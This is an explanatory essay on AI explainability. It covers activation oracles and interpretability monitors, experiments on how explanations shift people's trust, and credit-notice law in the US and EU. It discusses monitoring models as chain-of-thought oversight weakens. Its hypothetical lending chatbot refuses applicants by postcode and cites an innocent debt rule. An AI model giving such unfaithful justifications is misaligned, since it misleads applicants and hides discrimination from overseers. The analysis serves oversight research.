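An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model that produced it suspects it is being tested. Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, for instance because an earlier instruction told the model what to talk about. The oracle then has to generalize to questions whose answers nobody knows.

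Asking about a particular worry is convenient, but the oracle can guess an answer from the question. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible yes or no without any information from the activation. A description that mentions Russian without being asked is stronger evidence. In the case of the misplaced replies, probably no one would have thought to ask about Russian.

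Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident false answers. In one test, the model had been answering a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle's explanation for the string "C4YOURSELF" in the answer was that it was meant to be memorable, like a brand name. The researchers found such false answers harder to spot than false statements in the unprompted descriptions, because the invented reason fits the question. They trained the oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better oracles are surely possible.

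### Use in monitoring

Developers also have reason to want such tools, even while they are unreliable, because reading a model's output and chain of thought may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

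The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. If a monitor raises a false alarm, an investigator can check and dismiss it, whereas a refused applicant has only the reason in her letter. For a monitor, missed problems are more serious than false alarms, and Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that finding nothing with attribution graphs would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

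## How explanations affect trust in a decision

Most people who receive an explanation cannot rerun the model or inspect its activations. A loan officer, for example, sees a chatbot's recommendation and a paragraph of reasons, and has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Researchers study such decisions by giving people a machine's answers with and without explanations, then counting how many right and wrong answers they accept.

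### Trust and warranted trust

These experiments measure trust by how often people follow a machine's recommendations. That trust is warranted to the extent that people follow the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right, and then reviews a similar batch with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
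|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 74 |

She trusts the chatbot more, since she now follows 90 of its recommendations instead of 70. But she no longer distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones. She used to follow 75 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones, and now she follows 90 percent of both. She makes four more correct decisions only because the chatbot is usually right. If it were right half the time, the same change in her behaviour would cut her correct decisions from about 63 to 50.

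A plausible explanation can have this effect because a language model can write a convincing argument for either answer. If the arguments for wrong answers are as convincing as those for right ones, they give the officer a reason to agree more often but don't help her decide when to agree. If every explanation persuaded her, her review would add nothing, because she would be right exactly as often as the chatbot.

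Explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice, but early experiments tended to miss this problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that most of them used systems much more accurate than the participants, so people could improve just by agreeing more. It found the problem in its own experiments, where the systems were about as accurate as people. The tasks used reviews of books and beer, and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

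Explanations can also increase trust in a biased model. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote rules that hid a bail classifier's use of race and gender, and they tested misleading explanations on 47 law students. The explanations made the students trust the unfair model more, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of how researchers evaluate explainable AI.

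### What ratings reward

Developers often judge an explanation by asking people how reasonable it seems, or by comparing it with one that a person has written or drawn. Both methods measure plausibility. The 2023 critique cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative test, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

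For images, a common score is the area shared by the machine's explanation and a person's, divided by the total area that either covers. Suppose a radiologist marks 100 small patches of a chest X-ray as relevant to a diagnosis. An explanation that highlights 80 of those patches and 20 others scores 80/120, or 0.67. But suppose the network actually relied on the left-right marker at the edge of the image, as some networks trained to detect infections did. A faithful explanation would highlight only the marker and score 0. An engineer who chose the method with the higher score would discard the one that reveals the fault.

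The critique attributes this mistake to confusing prediction with explanation. People's answers are a sensible standard for a machine's predictions, because the machine is supposed to reach the same answers, but a poor standard for its explanations, because it may reach those answers in a different way. The critique argues that plausibility is still useful if explanations are more convincing when the decision is right than when it is wrong. Faithful explanations can help with this. For example, a doctor who sees that a diagnosis depends on the left-right marker has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

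Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared people's ratings with their ability to spot wrong answers. They gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

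Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw a different kind of explanation: R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

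| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in percentage points | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

People rated the one-sided argument highest, although the model that wrote it had not produced the answer and could not have known how R1 reached it. They rated the chain of thought lowest, although it was the only text R1 wrote while working out its answer. A chain of thought can also misrepresent a model's reasons, but these results show that a high rating is not evidence that an explanation came from the process that produced the answer.

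Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. Their results don't fully support this. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was wider with every kind of explanation than with none, and widest with the chain of thought. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47.3 percent, when people saw no explanation. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but only from 54.2 to 58.0 percent. The two-sided version looks promising because only it clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but groups of 25 are too small to confirm this.

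People also seem unable to tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which participants rated answers with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw each separately. This is unsurprising, since two explanations can use the same words even if only one describes what the model did.

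#### Preferred formats and missed errors

The format of a model's reasoning may affect how well people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, including a plain chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve, which sets out a plan and then carries it out. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted one error into some of the solutions. Fifty volunteers, recruited through announcements in university classes, tried to find the errors and later chose their favourite format.

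| | Plain chain of thought | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their favourite | 22% | 26% |
| Found the step with the inserted error | 95.5% | 57.1% |
| Reported an error in a correct solution | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that make checking harder. The formats differed greatly in how well people found errors, but the evidence about preference is weak, because the reported 26 and 22 percent represent only 13 and 11 of the 50 participants. When asked specific questions, such as which format made errors easiest to detect, participants most often chose the plain chain of thought, correctly. The difference in false alarms also rests on small numbers. Each person judged each format once, and roughly half of those solutions were correct, so the difference is probably about five false alarms against two.

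The experiment shows that a tidy structure doesn't guarantee that reasoning is easy to check. About two in five participants failed to identify any shift in the reasoning, even when a format explicitly marked the move from a plan to its execution.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. The study gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel is missing from a grid of shapes. Participants chose an answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

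| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. Adding the explanation raised their confidence slightly, with no further gain in accuracy. This is the clearest sign in the study of trust rising without better judgement.

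In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each solved ten of these puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four of them. The researchers measured how often people rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one instead. People who saw a written explanation did so in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 percent), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5 percent) for people who saw the probability the model gave to each option.

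The paper reports a highly significant difference between the conditions, but the test statistic it gives for corrections, 50.55, is the same as the one for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference in corrections is unproven without the right statistic.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because people who see a probability for every option learn which alternatives to consider, and because the probabilities and explanations came from different models. The group that saw only the AI's answer got 53.5 percent of the puzzles right, compared with 57.0 percent for the group with written explanations and 60.5 percent for the group with probabilities. So there is little sign that the explanations made people's decisions worse overall.

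Cohen and colleagues also say that ratings of trust and clarity predict performance poorly. In their own puzzle experiment, however, people rated the probabilities highest and did best with them. Ratings can track usefulness when people are rating something that helps them. But a high rating doesn't show that an explanation is useful, because useless explanations can also receive high ratings. For example, people gave the one-sided arguments high ratings for showing how R1 had reached its answers.

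### Larger experiments and pooled results

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test and registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

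Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, so an explanation evidently doesn't need to be pushy to increase trust. The extremely persuasive explanation had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off.

People who followed the AI more did not do better, even though it was right about 70 percent of the time. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came on cases where the AI was wrong. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. But *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 257 medical students making diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI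 was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended whether each proposal should pass. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that recommendations without reasons improved the screeners' decisions. Adding written reasons made the screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

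Explanations don't always increase trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, some an explanation of its uncertainty, and some neither. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 respectively, and the groups reported relying on the AI to a similar extent. People were more confident when the system was more certain, so they did respond to the information they had.

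*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 7,706 participants to compare AI advice with and without explanations. Most of the explanations were feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar cases, not the fluent prose of current chatbots. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to just above the 53rd. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

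A small average effect could result from large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so the type alone doesn't explain why results vary. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. They suggest that it matters whether people can learn through experience when they can rely on the AI.

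In studies with explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.3, although the range of plausible values, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain this contrast. Explanations also did not improve accuracy when Marusich and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every case.

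The effect of an explanation may also depend on who reads it and when. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI's answer was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations reduced excessive reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong when physicians saw explanations from a language model first. Reviewers may therefore catch more errors if they form their own view before reading the machine's recommendation.

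### When the reader can check

The best evidence for explanations comes from the same study that used the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
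| Explanation by LSAT experts | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 47.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations did much better than the AI alone or people who saw only its answers. The gain in accuracy is statistically strong, but the gain in corrections is less certain because the paper again reports the same test statistic for both.

Cohen and colleagues think written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also in words, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits the view, which Lim and colleagues cite from Fok and Weld, that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Lim and colleagues also cite a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people verify only when the effort is low enough. An LSAT explanation refers to a short passage on the same screen, so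 a reader can compare each step with the text.

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues partly supports this account. When people thought they might solve a problem given more time, seeing the one-sided argument was associated with a rise in accuracy from 47.4 to 61.0 percent. When they had no idea how to solve it, the rise was only from 46.7 to 51.2 percent. But the summaries had the opposite pattern and helped most when people had no idea. The groups are also small, because they come from dividing 25 people by their familiarity with each problem.

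A loan decision shows what makes an explanation quick to check. Suppose a lender's written rule is that monthly debt repayments may not exceed 40 percent of income. An applicant earns £2,500 a month, so her limit is £1,000, and her file contains 40 pages of bank statements. The chatbot recommends refusal. Its explanation is that she repays £650 a month on a car loan, shown on page 3, and £480 a month on a credit card, shown on page 11.

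The explanation saves the loan officer from searching the statements for repayments. She only has to confirm the income, read two pages and add two numbers. The total is £1,130, or about 45 percent of income, so the rule requires a refusal. If page 11 instead shows a £480 transfer to the applicant's own savings account, the confirmed repayments fall to £650, or 26 percent of income. The officer has then found a mistake and knows that the stated reasons do not justify a refusal. In this case the explanation increases warranted trust because she can easily check whether it is correct.

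The same format is much less useful for an approval. If the chatbot recommends a loan because the car repayments are only £650, the officer can confirm that figure on page 3, but another loan might appear on any of the other pages. She has to read them all to rule that out, so the explanation doesn't save her that work. A short list of repayments can prove that an applicant is over the limit, but not that the applicant is under it. A reviewer who checks only whether each statement in an explanation is true will miss omissions of this kind.

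The officer's check also doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful. The chatbot might have refused the applicant because of her postcode and then searched her file for a breach of the rule. Every figure would still be correct, and the officer would be right to uphold the refusal. But the officer would not discover that the chatbot searches harder for breaches when applicants come from that postcode, and approves people elsewhere with the same debts. To find that out, someone would have to compare the chatbot's decisions across applicants, or change the postcode in the application and run the chatbot again.

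## Actual reasons and good reasons in law and ethics

If an applicant's debt repayments exceed the lender's limit, the lender's rule requires a refusal, even if the chatbot refused her because of her postcode. The excess repayments are a justifying reason, which counts in favour of the refusal whether or not it affected the decision. The postcode is a motivating reason, which did affect the decision. Philosophers drew this distinction for people, who can act for one reason when a different one would have justified the same act. A program has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the motivating reasons for a machine decision are the factors that a faithful explanation would name.

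The applicant needs the justifying reason to judge whether the refusal should stand. If the lender misread her bank statements, she can correct the figures and apply again. She needs the motivating reason to know whether the lender treats people in other places differently.

### Good reasons that arrive too late

American courts have long dealt with this problem in human decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must review a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency's lawyers cannot justify the decision later with a better argument. Courts call such an argument a post hoc rationalization.

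*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Commerce Secretary said the answers would help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could support adding the question, but it still sent the decision back because the record suggested that the voting rights explanation was contrived and not his actual reason.

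A decision made partly for a bad reason can sometimes stand if there was also a good reason for it. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher, partly because of something he told a radio station, which the Constitution may have entitled him to say. He had also made obscene gestures at students. The Supreme Court let the board defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without the call to the radio station. The lender could not pass this counterfactual test by citing its debt limit, because its chatbot approves people with the same debts who live elsewhere.

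Legal duties to give reasons serve several purposes, not all of which require the actual reasons. A judge can often tell from a justification alone whether the law permits an outcome. But a duty to give reasons can deter people from acting on bad reasons only if they have to state the reasons they acted on, because otherwise they could act on a bad reason and offer a good one.

### What an American refusal letter must contain

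US credit law asks for the actual reasons. Amendments made in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for it, publishes an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in the letter must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Several more specific rules follow from this:

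- If a scoring system made the decision, the letter may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the letter must name that fact.
- If the application lacked some information but the lender had enough to decide and refused on other grounds, it may not give "incomplete application" as the reason.
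- If a credit bureau's score contributed to the refusal, listing what lowered that score is not enough. The lender must also give the reasons for its own decision.

The letter blaming low income for a refusal based on postcode would break the first of these rules twice, by citing a factor that the program never scored and omitting the one that it did. The lender could not defend the letter by saying that low income is a plausible reason, because the CFPB requires lenders to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

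The regulation sets a much lower standard for intelligibility. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. "Area of residence" would presumably be an acceptable reason for the postcode refusals. It would be faithful but would not tell the applicant which areas the lender avoids or what could justify avoiding them.

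According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress had two purposes in requiring these letters. It expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, which works only if the explanations are faithful. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their applications or correct errors. A list of accurate factors can serve the first purpose but do little for the second.

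### From a score to a letter

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in these letters, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues examined which of the procedure's choices the law and its purposes support. The procedure starts from a model that estimates an applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cutoff.

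1. Convert the probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that a higher number means a less favourable application.
2. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
3. Choose a reference profile, meaning a set of values that the model would approve.
4. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch raises the log-odds. Average the results over every possible order.
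5. Name the factors with the largest averages. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

Step 4 calculates a version of the Shapley value called baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, which gives no credit to a factor that the model ignores. A careless choice in step 2 could still mislead the applicant. If the lender grouped postcode with years at the current address and gave the factor the more innocent-sounding name "residence history", the applicant would not learn from the letter that it included postcode.

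#### Compared with whom?

The reference profile can determine which reason comes first. Suppose each percentage point of income spent on debt adds 0.05 to an applicant's log-odds, and each missing year of credit history adds 0.2. An applicant spends 45 percent of her income on debt and has two years of credit history.

| Reference profile | Contribution of debt | Contribution of short history | First reason in the letter |
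|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 40% on debt, 6 years | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | Credit history |
| Very strong: 20% on debt, 8 years | 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | Debt |

Both calculations describe the model correctly. But her debts are close to those of people who barely qualified, so the second letter draws attention away from her main shortfall.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference near the approval line. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and she wants to know what she would have needed to qualify. One of the CFPB's two example methods makes a similar comparison, with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature.

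The argument is convincing as a guide to good practice, but the law does not require lenders to follow it. In the CFPB's other example, the lender compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, including those it refused. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different principal reasons, and both could comply with the law.

#### Problems that only matter together

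Shanklin and colleagues find less support for how the procedure divides joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and recent credit inquiries each raise the log-odds on their own.

| Problem in the applicant's record | B-Shap contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this changes |
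|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant missed the cutoff by 3.5. Correcting either of those problems alone would not get her the loan, but correcting her utilization would. If the utilization figure was a mistake, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

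Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case. But when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as with the two flags, this method would assign no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the letter count against dividing joint effects in some cases, but they don't offer a replacement rule. A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by running both calculations and naming any factor that ranks highly on either. In this example, it would list all four problems, which is within the CFPB's suggested limit.

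The procedure assumes a model with a fixed list of features. If a chatbot made the decision, the lender could not simply copy the reasons the chatbot gave. The lender would have to test those reasons and factors the chatbot did not mention. The lender remains responsible for the letter's accuracy.

### The rules after April 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but kept the duty to give accurate reasons. The agency's summary, on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, lists changes in three areas: discrimination claims based on effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary does not list notices of refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the amendment did not affect them.

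Accurate letters are more important now that Regulation B no longer recognizes claims against neutral policies that fall more heavily on a protected group without sufficient business need. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removing these claims took effect on July 21, 2026, but lenders still may not treat people differently because of race or sex, or deliberately use a neutral factor as a proxy. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects.

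An applicant who objects to the flagged postcode under Regulation B would therefore need evidence that the lender chose it as a proxy for race. A truthful letter could be her first sign that the lender uses postcodes. The consumer advocacy group NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending.

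The CFPB also published two circulars about AI and refusal letters. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

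The two AI circulars were among 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew together. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens, but identified no error in the circulars. Because the circulars interpreted existing duties, their withdrawal does not permit a lender to give inaccurate reasons. It does remove two clear statements of how those duties apply to AI, and the agency announced in the same notice that it was reducing its enforcement.

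However, Liput (2026) reports in the trade magazine article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, requiring lenders to give specific and accurate reasons even when nobody can interpret their models. The report is unconfirmed. It may be a mistake, because the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 dealt with the same subject and has a similar number. Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the regulation in June 2026, discuss the withdrawal but mention no replacement.

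### The procedure "actually applied" in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is the main source of a right to an explanation in the EU. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It applies at least to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this required a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

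The EU's Court of Justice gave a clearer answer in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. When the customer asked how the agency had reached that result, it supplied information that indicated good creditworthiness, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

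The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the customer must be able to understand which data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of counterfactual explanation in 2017.

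The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be faithful and intelligible, but still allows it to be incomplete. If a refusal depended on both the postcode and another loan, the lender could list everything in the application as data it used, then tell the applicant only what difference the loan made. The American rule against omitting a principal reason addresses this problem more directly.

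The Court was stricter about secrecy, ruling that a company cannot refuse to answer just because it considers its method a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This gives the authority or court a chance to compare the explanation with the system, which the customer could rarely do alone.

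This GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions. That leaves a larger gap than it may appear, since a lender can have a loan officer approve each recommendation. The Court narrowed the gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA by holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The right still doesn't apply when an officer weighs the case independently.

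#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. Article 86 applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human has the final say. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes for the leasing industry.

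"Clear and meaningful" mainly requires that people can understand the explanation, and Article 86 has no equivalent of the American phrase about factors actually considered. A requirement that the explanation be faithful has to be inferred from the purpose of the right. According to a recital in the Act, which helps courts interpret it, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a false account would be a poor basis. But "the main elements of the decision" could refer to the officer's stated grounds for a refusal and not to whatever led the chatbot to recommend it. If the officer cites the debt limit, it is uncertain whether Article 86 would also entitle the applicant to learn about the postcode.

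It is also unclear whether applicants can use the right yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date, 2 December 2027, applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the postponement does not cover it and the right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

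### Whether a justification is enough

These laws mostly assume that a lender can find out why its model refused someone. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen doubt this in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They argue that explanations from separate, post hoc methods cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision, guide people's plans or support judgements such as blame. They call such methods "insincere-by-design", because a second algorithm produces a story about the first. They would prefer lawmakers to choose openly between readable and unreadable models, and to accept that readable ones may sometimes be less accurate.

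The criticism is right about a surrogate model or a chatbot's paragraph that nobody has tested. But an explanation produced after a decision can still be true of that decision, as a properly computed counterfactual is. The lender's sincerity depends on what it tells the applicant about that explanation.

Scott Robbins makes a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He argues that the result of a decision, such as a refused loan, needs explaining, rather than the process that produced it. The "catch" is that a person must be able to check whether the machine relied on acceptable considerations. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, they do not need machine learning to make the decision.

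That last step does not follow, because a lender may know that debts and missed payments are acceptable grounds for refusal and that race is not, without knowing how much weight a missed payment should get compared with a year of credit history. It can learn the weights from data and still check the list of factors. Focusing on results also does not remove the need to understand the process. An applicant refused because of her postcode and one refused because of her debts receive the same result, and only the process distinguishes the two cases.

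In 2026, Babic, Cohen and Julian Savulescu argued for a standard of justifiability, under which the central question is whether a decision can be defended. This standard suits some decisions well. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. Similarly, a patient could reasonably accept a machine's recommendation if trials showed that patients who followed its recommendations did better.

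A loan is harder to treat this way, because the lender and the applicant want different things. The lender could use the debt limit to justify every refusal in the flagged postcode while ignoring the same limit elsewhere. To justify its conduct as a whole, it would also have to defend its approvals and explain why similar applicants got different answers, which would require finding out that the postcode made the difference. It is useful to require that decisions also be justifiable, since a faithful explanation may reveal a terrible reason, but in this case the lender cannot meet that requirement without the actual reason.

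#### Are these reasons at all?

Researchers often make explanations of machine decisions easier to understand at the expense of completeness and even realism. John Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) argues that this is broadly the right approach. People explain one another's conduct by citing beliefs and aims, without describing neurons. In earlier work with Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, Zerilli argued that explanations of machine decisions should be pitched at a similar level. "Your application was refused because your debts are too high for your income" would be more useful to an applicant than a diagram of the network.

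One reply is that explainable AI does not provide reason explanations. A reason explanation says what a person took to count in favour of acting. A Shapley value of 0.5 for the postcode shows that the output depends on the postcode, but not that the program regarded the postcode as a ground for refusal. A simple program cannot regard anything as a ground. On this view, "because your debts are too high" describes only a cause, although it sounds like a reason.

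This is correct about the program, but the lender does have reasons. It chose the program, decided which facts the program could use and adopted the output as a refusal. An explanation of the program can identify the factor that produced the result, and the lender can then be asked why it is willing to refuse people on that basis. Zerilli is also right that the applicant doesn't need the details of the computation. A short explanation in everyday terms can be faithful if it names the right factor. The low-income letter is written at the level Zerilli recommends, but it names the wrong factor.

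### Holding machines to a higher standard

Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, questioned the value of explainable AI at an event in Sydney in 2017. He observed that people also decide first and explain when asked, and that their explanation may not be the true one. He suggested that machine learning might come to work the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another to explain them. If society accepts such explanations from people, it may seem unfair to demand more from machines. Zerilli and his colleagues likewise worried that regulators were setting an unrealistically high standard for machines because they overestimated how transparent people are.

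The psychological evidence supports only part of the premise, since people can also report their reasons accurately. The law also doesn't simply accept the explanations people give. The outcome of the census case depended on a human official's unconvincing reason. In American employment cases, a worker can win by showing that the employer's stated reason was a pretext for discrimination. Regulation B also covers human loan officers, and requires that their stated reasons relate to factors they "actually reviewed". This requirement is weaker than the one for scoring systems, since an officer can review a factor without being influenced by it. The law requires less of officers because nobody can look up how much weight they gave each factor, not because false reasons are acceptable.

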